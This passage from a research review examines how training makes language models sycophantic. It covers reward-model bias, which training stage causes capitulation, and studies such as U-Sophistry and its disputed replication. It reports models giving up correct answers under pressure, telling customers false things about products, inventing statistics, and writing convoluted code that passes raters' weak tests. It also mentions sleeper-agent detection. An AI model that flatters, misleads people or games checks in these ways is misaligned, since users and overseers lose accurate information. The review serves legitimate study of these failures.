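To see how often agreement scores higher in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with one to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

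The three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval always favors telling people what they want to hear. Some of the remaining prompts may also be poor tests of a preference for truth. The two instructions probably produced different styles as well as different conclusions, and a reward model might simply favor an encouraging tone, as the researchers note. At least one prompt asked for the model's favorite color, which involves no false belief to correct.

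*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids most of the style problem by comparing bare statements of the form "The answer is X". It measures how often a reward model that scores the right answer above a wrong one reverses that order once the user suggests the wrong one. Across five reward models, the rate ranged from 22% to 55% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 25% to 87% on multiple-choice math problems. The spread suggests that developers have considerable control over this link through their choice of reward model.

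Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They used one model's answers to split the prompts by the sign of the gap, then ran best-of-N selection on another model's answers. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic where the gap favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. This is good evidence for the second link, because the same procedure moved behavior in both directions, as the theory predicts. It may also explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results, since their tests could easily have had gaps of different signs.

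The researchers also found that a model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than a fine-tuned version. This can happen even if the reward favors correction on most prompts, because a minority can dominate the average. Suppose the reward favors agreement by one point on four prompts in ten, where the model starts at 30% agreement, and favors correction by one point on the other six, where it starts at 5%. At strength 1, agreement rises to 54% on the four and falls to about 2% on the six. Overall sycophancy rises from 15% to 23%, because the model had little sycophancy to unlearn on the six prompts where the reward was sound. It is unclear whether this happened in the experiment, and a single pair of models can't rule out other causes.

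*From Preference Data to Personalization* tests training in a more controlled way, though with an AI judge instead of human raters. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write two grading rubrics for each, one favoring the value and one favoring its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric favoring social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

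The authors then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against the different rubrics. After 10 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies whose rubrics favored the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000, when it was positive for all 20 values. Since only the rubric differed within each pair, the reward must have caused the difference. The effect is modest, given that the authors chose the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

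Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias, even when the judge is instructed to avoid it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of Gemma, a Google model guided by a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which in theory would cancel the amplification.

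### Raters who judge answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement with a false belief. Raters may choose the more supportive answer out of consideration for the user, even if they don't share the belief, or they may share it and choose the answer that matches their own view. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers call this the author-coupling conjecture, and they did not test it.

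As a hypothetical example, suppose people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. A user who holds the belief and rates answers to their own prompt will favor agreement 70% of the time. If 40% of the public shares the belief, a randomly chosen rater will favor agreement 46% of the time, so the reward will slightly favor correction. If only 5% share it, the figure falls to 32%. Independent raters would therefore help more when the false belief is less common. They wouldn't help at all with raters who favor agreement merely to be kind.

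The existing datasets give the conjecture only weak support. It predicts the large gap on unfounded moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers were playing users, the gap on such claims was only 3.4 points. But HH-RLHF had the larger gap across all claims, and the two datasets differ in their raters, their topics and the models that wrote the answers. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote each prompt and to a stranger, and compare their choices.

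## Which stage of training makes models sycophantic

Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to the preference stage. This is reasonable, since raters slightly favor agreement, and Shapira and colleagues proved that optimization can amplify such a bias. But their formula takes the model's starting rate of agreement as given. If a model already agrees with users most of the time before anyone compares its answers, the preference stage can only be a secondary cause. Researchers can test this by saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each stage of training and asking every copy the same questions.

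### The early disagreement

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic compared models before and after RLHF in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask a question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. A model that ignored the user's views would match them about half the time. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed that tendency.

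The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, ran the language-research questions on OpenAI's models and found that only later instruction-tuned ones clearly agreed with users. A pretrained model called davinci matched the user's opinion 53.7% of the time, and 56.7% with a reworded prompt. A commenter suggested that Anthropic may have started not from a plain pretrained model but from one already fine-tuned to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant.

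Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found sycophancy in pretrained models with 62 billion or more parameters. It increased with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. The instruction-tuned models agreed with false sums when the user did, though they rejected the same sums otherwise. Training on synthetic examples reduced this effect. Instruction tuning is a form of SFT, so the result didn't depend on a preference-training stage.

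The companies had not published the checkpoints and data that outsiders needed to explain these differences. By 2026 several developers had published such material, so researchers could follow the same model from pretraining to release.

### Most of the score is there after SFT

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, all open models, at every stage of training. Tülu 3 is an earlier Allen Institute model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and SmolLM3 is from Hugging Face. They used Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, the ELEPHANT test of social sycophancy, and SycEval. SycEval measures how often a model drops a right answer to a mathematical or medical question when challenged with rebuttals that escalate from simple disagreement to citations.

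In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the model's score after its preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Social sycophancy rose most during SFT, from 41–53% in the pretrained models to 75–84%.

The 92% figure slightly overstates how much of the sycophancy on opinions was already present after SFT, because a model that ignored the user would still match their opinion about 50% of the time. Tülu 3 matched users' opinions 84.8% of the time after SFT and 92.0% after the preference stage, a ratio of 92%. Counting only agreement above 50%, the ratio is 83%. The four increases in sycophancy, out of nine comparisons, were also uneven across models: Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests, Tülu 3 on one and SmolLM3 on none. The result is therefore stronger evidence that pipelines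 differ than that preference training has any general effect.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. SFT examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from SFT, and datasets built around personas tended to score high.

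This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. When the researchers pushed Olmo 3 along its own direction, its sycophancy score rose by only 0.8 points out of 100, well within the margin of error. Models also learn from the difference between two answers in preference training, which counting examples doesn't measure. In all three models, chosen answers scored higher on the direction than rejected ones.

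### How neutral-looking pairs taught a model to give in

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Camila Blank and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia, found a much larger effect from the preference stage. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to Olmo 3 7B, all of which every model in their study answered correctly. A user then objected to the answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook said otherwise. Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after the preference stage. The final stage left the rate about the same.

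The preference data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11 of those, and this never led a model to abandon a right answer. An AI judge found that chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. By the log-odds rule for mixed pairs, this corresponds to a reward gap of about −2.1, so training on the data should have led the model to correct people.

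Blank and colleagues traced the rise in sycophancy to the models that wrote the answers in the preference pairs. For about half the pairs, the Allen Institute took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model of the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, without asking anyone which answer was better. The theory was that the model being trained would learn what made the large model better. But on this test, the large model gives in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one.

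DPO defines its reward as a log-ratio of probabilities. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) ≈ log [p_chosen-model(y) / p_rejected-model(y)]

Anything the large model does more often than the tiny one gets a positive reward. Suppose the large model gives in to objections 45% of the time and the tiny one 2% of the time. The implied reward is then log(0.45/0.02) ≈ 3.1 for giving in and log(0.55/0.98) ≈ −0.6 for standing firm. The student's training data contains no objections, but each pair moves the student a little toward the large model's general way of answering, and it apparently picks up the habit of giving in as well.

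To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. They also kept the original Qwen answers but swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as better. The model capitulated 12% of the time before training. Training with the original labels raised that rate to 35%, and training with the reversed labels lowered it to 0.6%.

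The reversal is strong evidence that the preference stage caused the rise, since nothing else changed. The evidence that the student copied the habit of giving in, in particular, is weaker. In these families larger models are often both more capable and quicker to give in, so a student that learned to resemble a larger model in general would produce much the same correlation.

Most of the increase in capitulation came from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase, while six other methods that train on contrasting answers produced at least as much as DPO. Removing as many as 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible hardly changed capitulation, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset, with little obvious flattery to delete.

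Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model judge answers from a large pool of models, and its preference stage slightly lowered capitulation. When Blank and colleagues instead trained the same SFT checkpoint on pairs from the large and tiny Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled. The preference stage can therefore make the same starting model more or less inclined to give in, depending on which models wrote the answers.

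### Deference and capitulation have different histories

Yao and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because they were measuring two different behaviors. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages (a lineage is a pretrained model and the versions trained from it). They asked each multiple-choice question once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. In other trials, they gave the same sentence, or a bare objection, after the model had answered.

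Besides counting how often the answer changed, the researchers measured the model's lead, which is how strongly it favored its own answer over the suggested one in log-odds, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduced that lead. Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 1 (odds of about 2.7 to 1) and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, so it switches answers. If further training raises the lead to 5 (about 150 to 1) and the same suggestion then pushes it by 3, the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion moved it twice as far. In the actual models, later training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, so a count of changed answers can make a model look more independent than it is.

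Every pretrained model showed some deference to claims in the prompt. The models already ranked sources by credibility, for example by giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is almost always wrong. The researchers picked ten such comparisons and checked them in each pretrained model and its released version on four datasets. The two versions ranked the sources the same way in 196 of 200 cases.

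Calling this sycophancy may be too strong, because much of the effect came from merely mentioning an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it moved models at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did. In the pretrained models, the user's opinion shifted the log-odds by only about one unit more than such a mention did. In three of the lineages, that difference had grown to between two and four units by release, so later training considerably strengthened deference but didn't create it.

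Capitulation followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pretrained models that could be tested this way mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint abandoned right answers more often than its pretrained version did, even when both had held the answer equally firmly. On the fifth of answers they held most firmly, the released models still gave in between 6% and 52% of the time. Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT and less after its preference stage, whereas OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, capitulated more after each stage.

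Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a broader set of models, comprising 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Their 240 test items were short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's initial verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint had the same position to defend. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark.

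The neutral remark matters because weak models change their verdicts even without pressure. Near the end of its main pretraining, Olmo 3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after the user said they had been looking at the question again. Huang and Cai subtracted these changes to count only those that pressure produced.

Even by that stricter measure, most lineages yielded to users before SFT or preference training began. In Olmo 3, the extra flips under an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, the late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, more selective mix of text. The rise came just as the developers added data containing instructions. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the figure stayed low until SFT, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Between the pretrained model and the released one, the figure typically changed by 11 points, rising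 in some lineages and falling in others.

Training also changes which questions a model gives in on, and average scores don't show this change. Hermes 3 and Meta's chat model were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of flipping from 12% to 94%, but raised that of Meta's model only from 49% to 60%. Huang and Cai found that the behavior of pretrained models predicted little about which items would sway the released version. The SFT checkpoint's behavior predicted part of the pattern, and the preference-stage checkpoint's behavior predicted most of it. Preference training can therefore change which questions a model is sycophantic on while leaving its average score nearly unchanged.

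### Why the studies of the same models differ

Blank's and Yang's teams both tested Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, so differences between models can be separated from differences between tests. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers at each stage where the teams reported it. Blank's team did not test pretrained models and reported Tülu 3's change only as a slight decrease.

| Model and behavior | Study | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference stage | Final |
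|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, gives in to a bare objection | Blank and colleagues | – | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| Olmo 3, gives in to escalating rebuttals | Yang and colleagues | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Olmo 3, matches user's opinion | Yang and colleagues | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Olmo 3, social sycophancy | Yang and colleagues | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3, gives in to escalating rebuttals | Yang and colleagues | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
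| Tülu 3, matches user's opinion | Yang and colleagues | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3, social sycophancy | Yang and colleagues | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The findings on Tülu 3 don't really conflict, since both teams, and Yao and colleagues, found that the preference stage lowered capitulation. The same stage raised agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 points, so even for a single model, which stage makes it sycophantic depends on the behavior measured.

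Both teams found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after SFT, but one measured an increase of 20 points and the other 3.3. Differences between the tests probably explain most of this gap. Blank's team used questions that every model answered correctly, and objections with no real argument behind them. The SFT model rarely gave in, which left plenty of room for an increase. SycEval's rebuttals include justifications and citations, and the SFT model already yielded to them 60% of the time. Neither team ran the other's test, so this explanation remains a guess.

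Huang and Cai found that training the Instruct version of Olmo 3 *lowered* capitulation. They and Blank's team can both be right, because Huang and Cai compared the released model with the pretrained one, while Blank's team started from the SFT checkpoint. SycEval scores fall from 78% to 60% during SFT and then climb to 68%, so the later stages raise capitulation, but the released model still capitulates less than the pretrained one.

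It is harder to tell whether pretrained models capitulate at all. Yao and colleagues found that they mostly don't, except on a dataset with only two options per question. When there are only two options, doubting one suggests the other, and Huang and Cai's moral verdicts always had two. Yao and colleagues also didn't test Olmo 3, whose pretraining included instructions. Other results are still unexplained. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge.

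### The reward in Olmo 3's final stage

Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose 11.7 points in the final stage, the largest late increase in the table. That is surprising if the final stage rewards only answers that a program can check, since agreeing with a user about politics doesn't help a model answer a math problem correctly.

The reward also covered general chat, which made up 49,950 of the 171,950 prompts in this stage, or about 29%, according to Ettinger and colleagues. For these prompts, an AI judge, Qwen3 32B, scored the quality of each answer between 0 and 1, in some cases by comparing it with a reference answer and in others without one. The same model had written many of the chosen answers in the preference stage. The developers also dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which gave the policy more freedom to move toward answers the judge scored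 highly.

The judge may have favored agreement, but nobody has isolated its effect. The same stage included 38,000 prompts that rewarded the model for following precise instructions, and the model could plausibly have generalized from obeying users to agreeing with them. The model did not become more likely to give in when users objected without giving a reason, so only some forms of sycophancy increased in this stage. Rerunning the stage without the chat prompts would help separate these explanations, and the Allen Institute has published the data needed to do so.

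### How much this tests human approval

AI models, rather than human raters, made the comparisons in the preference data for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. These studies are therefore good tests of preference optimization on AI-made comparisons, but only indirect tests of what happens when people reward the answers they like. Yang and colleagues suggest that human preferences may be less to blame than developers' choices about data, but for these two models that follows almost automatically from how the preference data was made.

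Human approval may also have influenced Olmo 3 earlier, through the SFT examples. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers in their SFT data with new ones from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose training very likely involved human judgments. If GPT-4.1 had learned from raters to be reassuring, Olmo 3 could have learned the same manner by imitating its answers. The jump in social sycophancy during SFT would then be an indirect effect of training GPT-4.1 on human approval.

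Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. As a preliminary check, they scored the Stanford Human Preferences datasets on their internal measure of sycophancy and found lower scores than for the models' own SFT or preference data. This is only slight evidence against human influence, because the measure captures how agreeable the text is, not which answers people preferred. It also doesn't show where GPT-4.1 got its manner. To exclude that indirect influence, someone would have to train a model on answers written by people, with no chatbot text in its pretraining, and test it before and after training it on real raters' comparisons of its answers.

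Other evidence concerns whether models defer in order to please. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions with a false claim attached. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but an expert or a reference work swayed them far more than the user did. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually sided with the source.

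The researchers then told the models that their answer would go either to the user or only to a private grader who checked facts. The user's false belief swayed the models about equally in both conditions. This is evidence against the explanation that the models calculate how to win the user's approval, although the instructions in both conditions also said that only factual accuracy would affect the score, which may have removed any reason to flatter. The result doesn't count against approval training as the origin of the behavior, because training could leave a model with a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer.

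The theorists correctly predicted that models would agree with people, but the simplest version of their explanation, that agreement appears because a preference stage rewards it, fits only some of the evidence. Pretrained models already defer to claims in a prompt, and SFT accounts for most of the rise in social sycophancy that Yang's team measured between pretraining and release. A preference stage clearly did raise capitulation in Olmo 3, but the cause was a contrast between two models, which no rater had judged and no theorist had mentioned. The explanation could still be right indirectly, if the habits that SFT passes on began with some other model's raters.

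Two Anthropic studies, one by Perez's team and one by Sharma's, come closest to testing the effect of human approval directly, and neither traced sycophancy wholly to reinforcement learning. Together they cover only Anthropic's models from 2022 and 2023, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on those models at each stage of training.

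## Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

A wrong answer can win approval without agreeing with the user. It can sound certain, run long or quote impressive figures, and a rater with no time to check may take any of these as a sign that it is right. The theorists predicted that training would teach models to exploit these habits, so that raters would accept a larger share of their mistakes. Far fewer experiments have tested this prediction than the one about agreeing with users.

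### Confident answers hide their errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score answers for overall quality and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, which are obvious at a glance.

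The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. By the researchers' own count, which they acknowledge is not strictly unbiased, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, yet the crowdworkers reported more errors in them. Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores at 0.68, though that could be partly because good answers tend to sound assertive.

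Raters may penalize doubt more than they reward confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the answers raters chose contained no more expressions of certainty than those they rejected, but that raters did penalize hedging. A reward model followed a similar pattern, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Penalizing hedges removes information, because a model that is 60% sure of an answer then writes the same plain statement as a model that is 99% sure.

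The bias also applies to confidence stated as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model tested tended to favor responses with high confidence scores over those with low ones, though to varying degrees. Models trained with RLHF consistently overstated their confidence on all five datasets in the study.

Reward models also have weaknesses that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on pairs of answers that differ in one feature of style. The reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with most human judges in 39.4% of evaluations overall, and in more than half of those that tested vagueness or jargon. A policy that learns to write jargon may therefore score well without misleading anyone. To find out whether training makes a model more misleading,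 researchers have to show its answers to people.

### An assistant that knows more than the customer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shopping assistants. A customer might ask for a television with 8K resolution. The assistant has a table of each product's features, but the customer sees at most the price and relies on the assistant for the rest. The customer picks a product, then compares the service from two conversations before finding out whether the product has the feature. Training on these comparisons made customers more satisfied but left them worse off. In one version, the average value of their decisions fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1.

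*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, examined what the assistants claimed. The table shows how often one assistant, based on Llama 3 8B, told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
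| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose that half the products have the feature and the table always shows which ones. Before training, when the assistant tells a customer that a product has the feature, the customer can be 88% sure that it does. After training, the figure is 59%, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The assistant apparently still knew the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and reading off the probability it gave to each option. Training changed those probabilities much less than it changed the claims. The researchers summarize the difference in a "Bullshit Index", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth:

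index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

The index is near 0 when a model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and near 1 when they are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, since its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index by about 0.29, which suggests that the assistant became more indifferent to the truth rather than systematically dishonest.

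Training also made true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, more harmful to customers. Before training, these statements were associated with a loss of about 0.49 points of value to the customer. After training, the loss was 0.89 points, more than for any other kind of statement in the study. These results depend on an AI judge's labels, and people who labeled the same kinds of statement agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The figures in the table are more reliable because they only require deciding whether the assistant claimed the feature.

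Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer who rewarded the assistant. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding immediate satisfaction teaches a model to make false claims when the judge can't check them. It is weaker evidence about human raters, who might be more suspicious of an assistant that always gives good news.

### The experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human raters' judgments of a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They used tasks with known solutions and counted how many of the wrong answers the raters accepted. They call an increase "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry", because nobody designed the training to make wrong answers more convincing.

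One task was reading comprehension, with questions from a dataset called QuALITY. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The other task was programming, with problems from a benchmark called APPS. The model wrote a Python program for each problem. Problems had an average of 34 official tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

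The researchers fine-tuned two small models on examples, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, and then applied reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first observed how raters check code. Raters wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

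For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could read the passage. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

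Approval rose in all three settings, while accuracy hardly improved.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

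The share of wrong answers that raters accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading and 18.3 on programming, which the abstract writes as 24.1% and 18.3%. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers on both tasks.

The three-minute limit made the reading task very hard to judge. A passage of 5,000 tokens runs to almost 4,000 words, so most people would get through a quarter of it at best. Even before reinforcement learning, raters did only a little better than a coin flip. After training with the first reward model, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better by ignoring the argument and guessing. (An answer of "not sure" counted as rejecting the model's choice, so these were not all confident mistakes.)

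Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This was sensible, because otherwise the trained model's remaining mistakes might have been on harder questions. But their sampling method implies there were only about 100 such questions in each setting. If one person judged each answer, the margin of error on each increase would be roughly 13 percentage points either way. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

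A few careless raters can't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% to 76% of the raters on the reading task, depending on the reward, and for nine of the ten programmers. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. As a control, the researchers rewarded models for correctness, using the known answers and the full set of tests. Those models became more accurate, and their false positive rates rose much less, so the larger increase probably came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

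### How the trained models misled people

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but the evidence became more believable. One question asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. Before training, the model gave a vague argument for the wrong option. After training, it defended the same option with invented statistics about gains to the British and American economies, and a rater commented that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also argued more consistently for one option, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily.

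On the programming task, wrong programs from the earlier version usually failed the first test that a rater wrote. Wrong programs from the trained version could pass all of a rater's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions. In one case, the trained version's program passed 27% of the official tests, while the earlier version's passed 58%. The earlier version's program was clear enough that raters could find its mistake by reading it. The trained version's program was so tangled that raters relied on running their own tests, and it passed them all.

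The programming task rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and raters also relied on easy tests, so training produced programs with mistakes that easy tests don't reveal. The robot hand in front of the camera came about in the same way.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, at detecting a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the new model, the best version of the probe did little better than chance. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has something like an internal signal for misbehaving, while a model that has drifted into making convincing mistakes does not. If so, methods for detecting deliberate deception won't help much with this problem.

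### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they became suspicious of the experiment while trying to build on it. The models they trained with the published code gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen's team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues also found two problems in the code for the reading task that they consider major bugs.

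The first concerned the reward model, which received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. It therefore could not determine whether a quotation was real or an answer was correct, and could only learn which arguments sound right.

The policy was also missing most of each story, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 88% did not. In most cases, then, the policy could only guess an answer and make up a justification, and the reward model could not penalize it for doing so.

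*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two actions earn exactly the same reward, an arbitrarily small addition to the reward can make either of them strictly better. If the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, right and wrong answers are tied, so even a slight bonus for confident prose can determine what the model learns to write.

Chandna and colleagues first reran the training with the original code and again saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't read texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. After these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

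The new model and instructions might have caused some of that improvement. Chandna and colleagues tested this by keeping both but removing the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the story. They also report that "reward hacking" had disappeared even in this version, meaning that the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. This definition is narrow, because a model can become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat. Accuracy had also fallen by only about two points in the original experiment. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether people would have found the wrong answers more persuasive.

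The replication has larger gaps, most of which the researchers point out. They reran only one of the three settings, the reading task with Chatbot Arena preferences. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the improved model's remaining mistakes were.

As a rough illustration, suppose the rerun model answers 100 questions. Before training it gets 51 wrong, and if raters accept 47% of those, they are misled 24 times. After training it gets 28 wrong, and even if raters now accept 70% of those, they are misled only 20 times. Each mistake would be more convincing, as the theorists feared, but people would end up with fewer false beliefs. The rerun makes the drop in false beliefs likely, but it did not test whether mistakes become more convincing.

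The programming result is less doubtful. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions because they were too long for the model's input. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues suggest these flaws as possible explanations for the programming effect, but they did not rerun the training. They write that they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws accounted for most of the effect.

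### The reply, and what the dispute leaves open

Wen's team answered in a statement that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique. They say they left the story out of the reward model's input on purpose, to simulate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They add that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that leading AI companies can probably afford to avoid it but many smaller ones can't. They also stand by the word "unintended", because they never prompted the model to deceive, gave it examples of deception or rewarded it for fooling people, though they concede that intention is a matter of degree.

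Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices, which is nearly right. A table in the paper's appendix omits the story from the inputs to the task-specific reward model. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a careful reader could not have worked out the setup from the table.

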